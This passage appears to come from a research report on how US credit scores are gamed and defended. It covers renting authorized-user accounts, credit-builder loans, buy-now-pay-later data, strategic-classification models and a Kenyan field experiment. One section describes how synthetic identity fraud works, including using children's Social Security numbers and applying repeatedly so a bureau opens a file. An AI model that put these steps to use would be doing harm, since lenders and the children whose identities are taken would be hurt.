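The researchers then compared young authorized users with other young borrowers who had the same initial score but no borrowed history. The authorized users were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt. Among those who had borrowed long histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points.

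Authorized users' scores tended to fall after a few years to a level that better matched their risk, but many had already benefited by then. Authorized users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to get approval for a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. The researchers estimate that 30 extra points would save about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000. In 2007, a place on a stranger's card cost $1,000 to $2,000.

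Bach, Campa and colleagues (2023) also found in *Born to Be (Sub)Prime* that inherited credit histories raise young people's first scores. In their data, initial scores were very persistent and had lasting effects on access to credit, including mortgages. This seems to conflict with the finding that the extra points fade, but both can be true if early access to credit helps some young people build a good record of their own, while those who fall behind lose their advantage.

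Being added to someone's account for free usually depends on having a relative with good credit. In the 2003 data, 39.5 percent of white borrowers had an authorized-user account, compared with 19.9 percent of Black borrowers. But the Federal Reserve's hypothetical card would have raised Black borrowers' scores by an average of 7.5 points, compared with 5.5 for white borrowers.

### How the accounts can help prediction and still inflate scores

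The Federal Reserve compared a model that counted authorized-user accounts with one that didn't, and found that counting them slightly improved predictions. The 2026 study instead tested whether the score gives these accounts too much weight. It compared people with equal scores and found that authorized users were riskier than their scores suggested.

Suppose a large group of young people would all score 800 on the invented scorecard from their own accounts. Half have no borrowed history, and 20 percent of them default. The other half are on a parent's card, and only 17 percent of them default, perhaps because their parents help when money is short. Being on a parent's card therefore helps predict default, but suppose the scorecard adds 80 points for it. A score of 880 implies a default rate of 12 percent, so these borrowers default more often than others with the same score. Adding 30 points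 instead would have matched their actual default rate of 17 percent.

The studies also cover different people. The Federal Reserve's sample included adults of all ages, many of them married, and everyone in it had at least one account of their own. The newer study concerns young people whose first scores may rest entirely on a relative's account. Giving that account too much weight would do the most damage when the file has nothing else to offset it.

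Neither study measures how well people who pay strangers for account history later repay their own debts. A stranger won't cover the buyer's missed payments, as a parent might for a child, so we expect a rented account to predict the buyer's repayment even less well than a parent's card predicts a child's.

Avery and colleagues suggested that scorers might keep the accounts but treat them differently from a person's own. In the example, a scorer could add 30 points instead of 80. That number would be right only while the accounts came from parents. If a third of them came from brokers, and the buyers defaulted at the same 20 percent rate as people with no borrowed history, the average default rate among authorized users would rise to 18 percent and the right number of points would fall to 20. A scorer that couldn't tell the two kinds of account apart would have to lower the children's scores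 to correct for the buyers.

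## Invented identities and accounts designed to raise a score, from the 2010s

Someone who rents a stranger's account has their own credit file, whereas in *synthetic identity fraud* a criminal invents a borrower, builds a good credit history in that name, and disappears with the borrowed money. Credit-builder loans and bill-reporting services also create records mainly for use in credit scoring, but they are legal and serve real people, many with little or no credit history.

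### How an invented person gets a credit file

A synthetic identity might combine an invented name and birth date with a child's Social Security number, or be entirely made up. Victims of ordinary identity theft usually notice that someone has borrowed in their name. With a synthetic identity, often nobody complains, because the bills go to a person who doesn't exist and any child whose number was used won't apply for credit for years.

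The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes the usual sequence. The first lender typically rejects the application because the applicant has no credit history. But its inquiry leads the credit bureau to open a file, which makes the invented person look more real to the next lender. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender approves a small account, then pays on time for months or years to get higher limits and more cards. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection firm, estimates that nearly half of synthetic identities also become authorized users on other accounts. Finally, the fraudster spends up to every limit and stops paying.

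Suppose a fraudster invents Alex Reed and gets him a card. After two years of small balances and punctual payments, Alex has 650 + 0 + 60 + 200 = 910 points on the invented scorecard, so a lender expects 9 percent of people like him to default. His record is accurate, since someone did make every payment. But the scorecard's estimate is based on people who had to live with their credit history afterwards. A default would make borrowing harder for them for years, while the fraudster can abandon Alex's name.

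In 2013 federal prosecutors charged 18 people over a scheme that used more than 7,000 false identities to get more than 25,000 credit cards. The group also set up 80 sham companies, some of which sent the credit bureaus false reports of paid-off debts and backdated accounts. The group stole at least $200 million, or about $8,000 per card.

A change to Social Security numbers in 2011 made invented identities harder to spot. Until then, the first three digits showed where the government had issued the number, so a lender could check them against an applicant's history. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random, partly to protect them and partly to avoid running out, and the check no longer worked for new numbers.

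### Estimates of the losses

Federal agencies publish several figures for synthetic identity fraud, but the largest come from private companies.

| Who produced the figure | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Auriemma, a consulting firm | US lenders' losses in 2016 | $6 billion |
| A study cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston | Losses in 2020 | $20 billion |
| FiVerity, an anti-fraud firm | Losses in 2023 | $35 billion |
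| Financial institutions, in reports to the Treasury | Suspicious activity in 2021 | $182 million |
| TransUnion | Credit available to synthetic identities at the end of 2024 | $3.1 billion |

The $35 billion figure appears in the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, discusses the $182 million in *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024). The GAO says the true cost is probably higher because lenders may record the fraud as ordinary bad debt. When Alex stops paying, he looks like any other borrower who has run out of money, and the lender may not think an investigation is worth the cost.

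TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) covers only car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans, and only the false identities that the company can recognize. It is more useful for following changes over time. The credit available to these identities rose from $2.0 billion at the end of 2021 to $3.1 billion at the end of 2024, then fell to $2.6 billion at the end of 2025. TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* puts the figure at $2.4 billion in June 2026.

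Criminals haven't necessarily given up. TransUnion suggests they may be moving to less prepared industries, such as healthcare and education. The Federal Reserve cites a report that synthetic identity fraud increased eightfold worldwide in 2025, and warns that generative AI can run many false identities at once. TransUnion's figures show no such increase in American lending.

### Checking names against Social Security records

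The most direct defence is to ask the government whether a name, birth date and Social Security number belong together. Lenders have been able to do this since 2008, but at first they needed consent on paper. A 2018 law ordered the Social Security Administration to build an electronic version. The agency began a small pilot in June 2020 and opened the service to all eligible financial firms in February 2022.

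The service originally answered only "yes" or "no". Ten of the 16 firms that GAO interviewed said this limited its usefulness. A "no" could mean fraud, a typing error, or a name that didn't match the government's record. Officials were reluctant to give more detail, partly because it could help fraudsters exploit the system's tolerance for small mistakes.

The Social Security Administration then reversed its position and promised a cheaper and better service in *Social Security Announces Cost Reduction and Enhancements Plan* (2025). Kratovil's *eCBSV is Giving Us More Data* (2025) reports that lenders can now see whether the name, birth date or Social Security number failed to match. According to GAO, the agency also planned to open the service to other kinds of firms by June 2026.

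It isn't clear how much fraud the service has prevented. The agency's new targets cover measures like response times and the number of checks, but not fraud. TransUnion's estimate rose during the service's first years, then fell after the check became cheaper and more detailed. The check is best at catching invented people like Alex, and it can't stop a thief who has all of a real person's details, because those details match.

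### Loans that pay the borrower last

With a *credit-builder loan*, the borrower makes monthly payments before getting any of the money. The lender puts its own money, perhaps $600, into a locked savings account and reports the borrower's payments to the bureaus as payments on an ordinary instalment loan.

A study for the CFPB examined a loan that required 12 payments of about $54. After each payment, the lender released $50 to the borrower, who could withdraw it at once. A borrower who made every payment paid about $48 in interest and got a record of repaying a $600 loan. The borrower never had $600 of borrowed money to spend, and the lender took almost no risk.

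A *secured card* adds a card account instead. The customer leaves a deposit that protects the lender, and the file shows a limit, a balance and monthly payments. Both products can help someone who can't get a first loan because they have no credit history.

Opt-in services add bills that credit files usually omit. Experian Boost, which began in 2019, lets people connect a bank account and choose phone, utility, streaming and some rent payments to add to their Experian file. It counts only on-time payments, whereas a credit-builder loan can lower a score because the lender also reports late ones.

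### A randomized test in St. Louis

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020) summarizes an experiment with 1,531 members of a credit union who were interested in such a loan. Their average credit score was 560, and nearly two-thirds had less money in their credit union accounts than one monthly loan payment.

Researchers offered the loan immediately to a randomly chosen half of them and told the others to complete about an hour of online lessons first. Staff often waived the lessons, and only six people started them, but the extra step still put people off. In the first group, 30 percent opened the loan, compared with 12 percent in the second. The researchers compared everyone in the two groups, including people who never opened the loan, so that differences between the people who chose it and those who didn't couldn't distort the result.

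On average, the offer had almost no effect on credit scores, but this hid opposite results:

| | No existing debt | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having a score | Rose by about a quarter | Hardly changed |
| Average score, among people who already had one | Rose 8.9 points | Fell 3.1 points |
| Loan users who made at least one late payment on it | 45% | 36% |
| Late payments on other loans | No clear effect | Increased for people with instalment loans |

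The gap in score changes was 12 points across all participants. Because the offer persuaded only about 18 more people in every 100 to take the loan, the CFPB estimates a gap of about 60 points among those who took it. That estimate is rough because only about 180 participants had a score but no debt, based on the shares the CFPB gives.

One more monthly bill seems to have been too much for people with other instalment loans, even though they could get most of each payment back immediately. In the full study, *Credit building or credit crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) suggest that people may be overconfident or overlook future shortages of cash. They recommend steering people with existing instalment debt away from the loan or helping them pay that debt first. They found clear differences in the loan's effect on scores after six months, but not after 18.

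### What should a lender infer from a blank?

A lender learns something when a person chooses to add data, and may also learn something when a person chooses not to. Suppose 1,000 renters have the same credit score. Half always pay their bills on time, and 10 percent of them would default on a new loan. The other half sometimes pay late, and 30 percent of them would default. Without any bill data, the lender expects 20 percent of the group to default.

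Now the reliable payers can add their bills to their files. If a fraction *u* of them do so, the default rate among everyone who adds nothing is

(4 − *u*) / (20 − 10*u*).

| Reliable payers who add their bills | Default rate when a file shows no bills |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 80% | 27% |
| All | 30% |

If every reliable payer added their bills, lenders could infer that anyone who left them blank was unreliable. Economists often expect voluntary disclosure to become hard to avoid because each person who discloses makes silence look worse. But if only a fifth of reliable payers add their bills, lenders can infer almost nothing from a blank. Reliable payers may never have heard of the service, may pay rent in cash, or may not want a credit bureau to see their bank account. A lender that treats every blank as a bad sign would unfairly turn them away.

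A scorer also underestimates the group's risk if it raises scores for renters who add their bills but doesn't lower them for renters who don't. Suppose 80 percent of reliable payers add their bills, and the scorer raises their scores to reflect their 10 percent default rate. If it leaves everyone else at 20 percent, it will predict 160 defaults among the 1,000 renters, when there will be 200.

People can also choose which bills to add. Someone who has missed three rent payments can leave out the rent and add a streaming subscription, so a scorer should give that subscription less weight than it would if the scorer collected the same bills from everyone. Credit-builder loans are less vulnerable to this because borrowers must agree to reporting before anyone knows whether they will pay on time.

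### Do these products reveal sound borrowers?

One argument for adding such data is that credit scores leave many people out. CFPB research found about 26 million American adults with no credit file and another 19 million whose files were too thin or out of date to score. Burke and colleagues cite evidence that data beyond ordinary loan histories can identify "invisible primes", people who repay well but whose files don't show it.

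Their own results partly support this argument. People who opened the credit-builder loan later had scores 11 points higher than those who declined it, after adjusting for starting scores. Yet offering the loan had no average effect on scores. Burke and colleagues conclude that the people who chose it were already improving, so a lender could treat the choice as a good sign.

They therefore suggest that bureaus label these loans separately, as they do with secured cards. A scorer could then learn what opening one predicts instead of treating it like a car loan. But if advertisements persuaded everyone with a low score to open one, opening one would no longer distinguish people who were already improving.

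The evidence on defaults is weaker. A higher score doesn't show that a borrower will repay a new lender, and 39 percent of people who took the loan paid it late at least once. The CFPB and an earlier abstract of *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* say the loans didn't make credit scores less accurate. But in the 2022 version, Burke and colleagues say that limits in their data prevent firm conclusions about predictive power. A better test would use the method researchers applied to young authorized users, comparing later defaults between people with the same score who did and didn't have a credit-builder loan or added bills.

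### Debts that stay out of the file

Buy-now-pay-later loans create the opposite problem of real debts that don't appear in credit files, because most providers long kept them out. These loans usually split a purchase into four payments over six weeks. The five main American providers made 16.8 million loans in 2019 and 180 million in 2021, worth $24.2 billion, according to *How Does Buy Now, Pay Later Affect Customers’ Credit?* (Zeballos Doubinko and Akana, 2023). The average loan was only about $134, but a borrower could have several from different companies without any of them knowing about the others.

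Zeballos Doubinko and Akana matched survey answers to credit files from November 2020 and November 2021. Users applied for more credit than non-users, but the rest of their credit profiles didn't worsen significantly by comparison. This is only modestly reassuring because the study required a credit score on both dates, which excluded about 60 percent of users and 44 percent of non-users. Some of those excluded may have had no usable credit file, and hidden debts could matter most for them.

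Adding the loans to old scoring formulas could penalize people who repay them. If someone with one three-year-old card takes out five of these loans in a month, their average account age falls to about six months, and they lose 60 points on the invented scorecard even if they pay on time.

In spring 2025 Affirm, one of the largest buy-now-pay-later providers, began reporting all its loans to Experian and TransUnion. That June, FICO announced two versions of its FICO Score 10 that include buy-now-pay-later loans and group several together for some calculations, so that each one doesn't count as separate borrowing. FICO tested the approach with Affirm on more than 500,000 customers and said that scores typically stayed the same or rose for people with five or more Affirm loans. This result doesn't show whether the new scores predict default better.

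A lender in 2026 can still miss these debts if the provider doesn't report them or if the lender uses an older score that ignores them. Providers can choose whether to report, so a borrower who expects to pay late can look for one that doesn't.

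## Mathematical models and a field experiment on scoring people who respond, from 2015

Someone who pays $1,000 to be added to a stranger's credit card presumably expects the higher score to be worth more than that. Hardt and colleagues built this comparison of price and benefit into a mathematical model in which the scorer chooses its formula expecting people to respond to it. Other researchers have since used similar models to study who is worse off when a lender becomes stricter, and whether a scorer that keeps updating its formula ever reaches a stable one. One team tested a formula designed to account for people's responses on smartphone users in Kenya.

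### A cutoff of 620 that becomes 660

The model is a game with two moves. The scorer goes first and publishes a rule. Each person has features *x*, such as a balance or a score, and can change them to *x′*. They choose the *x′* that maximizes

*h*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*),

where *h*(*x′*) is what a person with features *x′* gets under the rule, and *c*(*x*, *x′*) is the cost of the change. The scorer wants to judge people correctly as they were before they changed anything.

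Suppose a lender wants to approve exactly the people whose unaltered score is at least 620. Approval is worth $400 to an applicant, and raising a score costs $10 a point. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 620, anyone up to 40 points short will pay to reach it. Someone at 590, for example, will spend $300 to get an approval worth $400. The lender therefore approves people with unaltered scores as low as 580.

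The lender can fix this by publishing a cutoff of 660. An applicant can justify paying for at most 40 extra points, so only people who start at 620 or higher will meet the cutoff. The lender then approves exactly the people it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule and many game it.

In this example, the cost of a change is the price of the new score minus the price of the old one. Hardt and colleagues prove that a scorer can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule from examples when costs take this form. For arbitrary costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a model of how spammers would respond. The method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were partly wrong and the spammers gamed only a little.

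### Who pays for the stricter cutoff

Raising the cutoff to 660 solves the lender's problem but harms creditworthy borrowers. Suppose 1,000 applicants have true scores spread evenly between 580 and 660.

| Cutoff | True scores of people who pay to pass | Loans to people below 620 | Total paid by people above 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 620 | 580 to 620 | 500 | $0 |
| 640 | 600 to 640 | 250 | $25,000 |
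| 660 | 620 to 660 | 0 | $100,000 |

Applicants spend a total of $100,000 on their scores in all three cases. People the lender doesn't want spend all of it when the cutoff is 620, while at 660 all the spending is by creditworthy people, who could otherwise have got their loans without paying to raise their scores.

Milli, Miller and colleagues prove in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019) that this trade-off is general. They define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost of reaching the cutoff for people who would repay, whether or not they choose to reach it. If it always costs more to look like a safer borrower, any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also imposes a larger burden. They argue that an institution should often choose a cutoff between the two extremes, such as 640 in the example.

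The burden also falls unevenly. If two people would both repay, but one has a score of 650 and the other 630, neither has to pay anything to reach a cutoff of 620. To reach a cutoff of 660, the first has to pay $100 and the second $300.

Milli and colleagues looked for this pattern in the 301,536 TransUnion scores from the Federal Reserve's 2007 report. Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher cutoff raised the average cost more for creditworthy Black borrowers. This difference in cost grew as the cutoff rose, at every cost per point they tried. Because they had to assume those costs per point, the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

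Some people also pay more per point than others. Dana could borrow $4,200 from her brother for free, while someone without such a relative might need an expensive short-term loan. Suppose a second group of applicants pays $20 a point, so that $400 buys them only 20 points. No single cutoff then sorts both groups correctly. At a cutoff of 660, the lender turns away people in the second group with true scores between 620 and 640, though it would like to lend to them. Lowering the cutoff to 640 lets them in, but it also lets in people from the first group with true scores between 600 and 620.

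### When a rule makes people better borrowers

The model so far treats every change as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, add the possibility that a change affects the target. They measure the improvement that a rule produces as

average outcome after people respond − average outcome before.

If the result is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise they say it encourages gaming.

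A *causal* feature affects the target, while a *non-causal* one is only correlated with it. Emergency savings are probably causal, because they help someone keep paying after losing a job. A record of punctual payments may mostly reflect a borrower's income and habits. Changing only non-causal features can't make anyone more likely to repay.

Miller and colleagues show that a scoring rule based entirely on non-causal features can still encourage improvement. If the easiest way to keep a clean payment record is to build up some savings first, rewarding the record also leads people to save. Reported utilization is less promising, because borrowing from a brother for a few days is a much easier way to lower it than working extra shifts for ten months. To predict whether a rule will encourage improvement or gaming, the scorer has to know which features affect repayment and which changes people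 will find easiest.

A scorer generally can't tell from correlations in credit files which features affect repayment. Miller and colleagues show that any method that could reliably find rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out cause and effect. Suppose savings and punctuality are directly linked, but nobody knows which affects the other. We could use the method to look for a rule that would increase punctuality when people can change only their savings. If it finds one, savings affect punctuality, and if no such rule exists, punctuality affects savings. Repeating this for each linked pair of features would reveal the whole causal structure.

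To reward improvement, a scorer therefore needs causal evidence, for example from a randomized experiment like the St. Louis trial of credit-builder loans.

### Updating the formula again and again

A scorer can also skip the cost calculations and refit its formula whenever new data arrive. But each update changes what people gain from altering their files, so the next batch of data will differ. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study when this process settles. They call a rule *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the data that people produce in response to it, so refitting on those data gives the same rule.

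Their main result depends on three quantities:

- *Sensitivity*, ε, limits how much people respond. If the weights in the rule change by an amount *d*, the distribution of people's data shifts by at most ε*d*. The size of the shift is the smallest average distance that we would have to move people's data to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- *Smoothness*, β, limits how suddenly the prediction loss can change direction. If the weights or a person's data change by *d*, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most β*d*.
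- *Strong convexity*, γ, means that the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ, so one set of weights is clearly best.

Repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ / β.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ.

Suppose a lender sets its cutoff each year at the average score of last year's applicants. The average minimizes squared error, for which β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. The cutoff has been steady at 600, but one year the lender sets it at 640 by mistake. If applicants raise their scores by half a point for every extra point on the cutoff, their average rises to 620. The next cutoffs are 620, 610 and 605, moving back toward 600. If applicants raise their scores by 1.2 points instead, the next cutoffs are 648 and about 658, and they keep rising.

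A stable rule isn't necessarily a good one, as the 620 example shows. The theorem doesn't cover this example, because the error from approving or rejecting someone jumps at the cutoff instead of changing smoothly. A lender that starts with a cutoff of 620 sees many applicants at exactly that score. Their true scores run from 580 to 620, and too many of them default, so the lender raises the cutoff slightly. Applicants then raise their scores to the new cutoff, and the lender keeps raising it until it reaches 640.

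By then the crowd's true scores run from 600 to 640. If risk falls steadily as scores rise, these people default on average about as often as honest applicants at 620, so the lender has no reason to raise the cutoff further. Yet a third of its loans go to people it would rather have refused. Any cutoff from 640 to 660 is stable in this sense, but only 660 gives the lender exactly the borrowers it wants. Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this result and point out that the lower stable cutoffs burden creditworthy applicants less. So even if US credit scores stayed predictive for decades, that wouldn't show that scorers had found the best possible formula.

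Perdomo and colleagues show that under similar conditions, the stable rule is close to the best one when people respond only weakly. When people respond strongly, retraining can fail badly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulate a scorer that uses three features, which half the population can game ten times as easily as the rest. Each retrained rule had an average squared error below 2 on the previous round's data, but above 1,000 once people responded to the rule. After 1,000 rounds, the scorer was still switching between relying heavily on the most easily gamed feature and giving it little weight. A rule that accounted for how hard the features were to game had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded. The authors chose the numbers to make gaming very damaging, so the simulation doesn't show how often this happens.

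### Underweighting data that people can alter

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2020) explains why a scorer usually relies too much on manipulable data, even after further updates no longer change its scoring rule.

Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's reliability, *r*, from a single number, *x*. The lender gives *x* a weight *w*, and people inflate it more when the weight is higher. They also differ in how easily they can do so, which we call *g*. The lender sees

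*x* = *r* + *wg*.

If *g* were the same for everyone, the lender could subtract the same amount from each applicant's number. Because it varies, a high *x* can mean either a reliable borrower or a skilled gamer. Let *r* and *g* be unrelated and measured from their averages, with variances of 1 and 2. The lender's estimate is *wx*, and its average squared error is

(1 − *w*)² + 2*w*⁴.

The first term is the cost of neglecting real information about reliability, and the second is the cost of gaming.

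| What the lender does | Weight on *x* | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes that nobody games | 1 | 2.00 |
| Ignores *x* | 0 | 1.00 |
| Retrains until the weight is stable | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Chooses the best weight and keeps it | 0.50 | 0.38 |

A lender that retrains takes the gaming in its current data as given and doesn't consider that a lower weight would reduce gaming and make the data more informative. Finding the best weight requires accounting for this effect, but that weight is hard to keep. If the lender uses a weight of 0.50 and an analyst refits the model on the resulting data, the analyst will find that 0.67 fits better. Using 0.67 would bring back some of the gaming and raise the error to about 0.51.

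The exception is when reliable people can raise *x* more easily than unreliable people. A raised *x* is then a sign of reliability, and Björkegren and colleagues find that the lender may do better by giving *x* more weight.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also tested these ideas on people with real money at stake, in an experiment they first described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that judge applicants partly by how they use their phones. In 2018, an estimated 27 percent of adults had such a loan outstanding. Some people had already learned to game the apps. According to a Bloomberg story cited in the paper, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

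Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid people for using their phones like someone with a particular characteristic, such as a high income. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of their calls, texts, movements and other phone use.

Participants received a new offer each week. In control weeks, they got the same payment whatever they did, so the researchers could record their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and sometimes deducted money for the behaviour instead of paying for it. They used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

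They assumed that changing a behaviour by *a* costs *ka*²/2 cents, where *k* depends on the behaviour and the person. Someone who earns *b* cents per action then does best by changing the behaviour by *b*/*k*. The last column shows this change for a payment of one cent per action.

| Behaviour | Estimated *k* | Extra actions in a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
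| Texts sent or received from 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who send a text | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Ability varied too. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then built two formulas for each characteristic, each using at most three behaviours. The ordinary formula came from LASSO, a standard method that picks a few predictive features and shrinks their weights. The "strategy-robust" formula also used the estimated costs. For income, the ordinary formula added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust formula lowered the amount for calls only slightly, to 0.54 cents, but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with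 evening texts, which are harder to alter.

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it classified as, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly chose which formula determined each person's payment and whether the person could see the formula. Those who could see it also got a calculator showing how much different behaviour would earn.

The results below combine all the characteristics tested. The error is the root mean squared difference between what the formula paid people and what they should have received given their actual characteristics.

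| | Ordinary formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When the formula was secret and nobody had a reason to game it, the robust formula was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, though that difference could be due to chance. When participants could see the formula, the robust formula's error was 11 percent lower than the ordinary formula's, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

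Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 percent, while replacing the secret ordinary formula with a disclosed robust one raised the error by only 9 percent. This suggests that a company like SCHUFA can lose much less accuracy from publishing its formula if it redesigns the formula first.

### How much the Kenyan result supports

Even without gaming, a regression on phone behaviour explained only about 3 percent of the variation in income and about the same share of the variation in scores on a reasoning test. Credit files predict default far better, so a credit scorer can lose more accuracy by cutting the weight on a useful feature.

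The 11 percent improvement is probably also larger than we should expect for a typical target. In an online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues (2026) say they chose characteristics partly because the two formulas for them differed, and warn that these characteristics may not be representative. For income alone, the robust formula's error was 19 cents lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

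The model of behaviour was only partly right. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary formula, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction for the robust formula was much closer, at $4.02 against an actual $4.13. About 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants could see the formula, compared with only 39 percent when they couldn't. Secrecy protected the formula partly because people guessed wrong, and borrowers who pool their results on a forum would probably guess better.

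The experiment also didn't include a formula retrained as people learned to game it, which a commercial lender would probably use. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did almost as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse. For the reasoning test, retraining eventually did worse than no retraining.

A lender would need its own estimates of how hard each feature is for people to change. The researchers observed people for several weeks, but many people apply for a loan only once. For the 2026 appendix, they repeatedly re-estimated the difficulty using one random week per person. The average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the original ones, but averaging hides how noisy any single estimate would be. They also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses had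 a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty, but using them substantially improved simulated accuracy for one of the two characteristics tested and made little difference for the other.

### Where credit markets depart from the models

The models usually assume that costs are fixed and known to the scorer. In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) give such strong assumptions as one reason few organizations used these methods. They suggest choosing the rule that does best in the worst case across a range of plausible costs.

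That helps only if the range includes the next trick. In the 620 example, suppose a broker starts selling access to an old card that adds 100 points for $300. Anyone with a true score of at least 560 can now reach the 660 cutoff. The lender could raise the cutoff to 720, but then someone with a true score of 650 who won't deal with the broker would have to spend $700 to qualify for a loan worth $400 to them.

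Real scorers also have less control than the scorer in the model, which chooses a rule and keeps it. Fair Isaac, for example, gave up its plan to ignore authorized-user accounts when banks objected. Loan officers and lenders respond to scoring too, and sometimes help borrowers raise their scores, so the money or effort a borrower needs can depend on how much someone else profits.

Gaming can also affect repayment directly. A borrower who spends $400 to reach a cutoff has $400 less for the first few payments. If defaults then rise, the lender can't easily tell whether the cause was that expense, a weaker economy or riskier applicants who qualified by gaming the score.

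The basic models assume the scorer learns from a representative sample of people whose true outcomes it knows. But a lender finds out whether people repay only if it approves them. If it raises its cutoff to 660, it stops collecting repayment records on people who can't reach that score, so it can't count how many good borrowers it turns away.

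## Whether the contest settled: predictive power, old versions and choice of score, to 2026

Lenders have decades of repayment results for the people they approved, but they never learn how the people they refused would have repaid. With the results they have, we can ask whether the contest over credit scores has settled. That could mean that scores still separate good risks from bad ones, that the old exploits have stopped working, or that the rules have stopped changing. In the United States, scores have kept most of their power to rank borrowers by risk, but most of the exploits still work for someone, and mortgage lenders are in the middle of their first change of score in decades.

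### Ranking borrowers through a crisis

A widely used commercial score ranked borrowers almost as well after the crisis of 2007 to 2009 as before it. Albanesi and Vamossy measured the score's Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, each quarter from 2006 to 2016. The Gini stayed above 0.70 (an AUC of just over 85 percent) until early 2011, fell to about 0.69 (84.5 percent), and then recovered to 0.72 (86 percent). Their introduction describes a notable drop during the crisis years, but their quarterly figures show only a small one in that period.

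Their own machine-learning model did better, with a Gini of about 0.80 until late 2008 and 0.84 afterwards. By the model's standard, the commercial score put 41 percent of people in the wrong risk category. The model was often right when the two disagreed. Among people the score rated subprime, 48 percent defaulted if the model also rated them subprime, but only 17 percent did if it rated them near-prime.

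This gap is weak evidence about gaming, because a newer statistical method could beat an older one even if nobody had tried to raise a score. The researchers also refitted their model for every quarter, and they note that scorers may accept limits that make a formula easier to justify.

Classic FICO offers a more direct test because its formula has not changed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required this score for decades on the mortgages they bought, and FICO itself calls it "20-year-old". Borrowers, loan officers and credit-repair firms have had that long to study it. In *"Lender choice" introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting* (2025), Glowacki, Huff and Ludden of the actuarial firm Milliman examined 45 million mortgages made between 2013 and 2023. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. The default rate dropped at every step up the Classic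 FICO scale, from 13.6 percent below 640 to 1.1 percent at 780 or above.

Classic FICO also holds up well against a newer rival. VantageScore (2025) claims that its version 4.0 predicts 11.2 percent more mortgage defaults than Classic FICO, but the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, found flaws in the company's comparisons. According to National Mortgage News, VantageScore averaged the three bureaus' scores for its own model but used the middle of three, or the lower of two, for Classic FICO. This favoured VantageScore because averaging removes some random error.

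The other flaw was selection bias. Lenders had already turned away many people with low Classic FICO scores, so the data contain few of the borrowers whom Classic FICO was best at identifying as risky. In the Milliman data, about 644,000 loans score below 640 on Classic FICO and 909,000 on VantageScore 4.0. After correcting both flaws, AEI found only marginal differences between the scores, as Sichelman reports in *'Great Credit Score War' Heats Up*.

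If the older formula can match one announced in 2017, two decades of advice on raising scores can't have destroyed its predictive value. The comparison doesn't rule out some damage, though, because both scores use the same credit files and a false record could distort both. These borrowers had also passed other checks, such as proof of income, which would have excluded some people with misleading scores.

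### Thin files

A credit score can predict well on average even if it was never very informative for some people. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied an earlier VantageScore using the TransUnion files of 50 million people. Its AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. To include applicants whom lenders had rejected, they checked whether those people later fell behind on other debts, such as car loans.

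Neither fitting separate models for each group nor giving disadvantaged groups more weight narrowed the gap much. About half of the gap came from differences in what the credit files contained, such as few loans, short histories or past defaults. Most of the rest was among people with no defaults on file, and adding payday-loan records didn't explain it.

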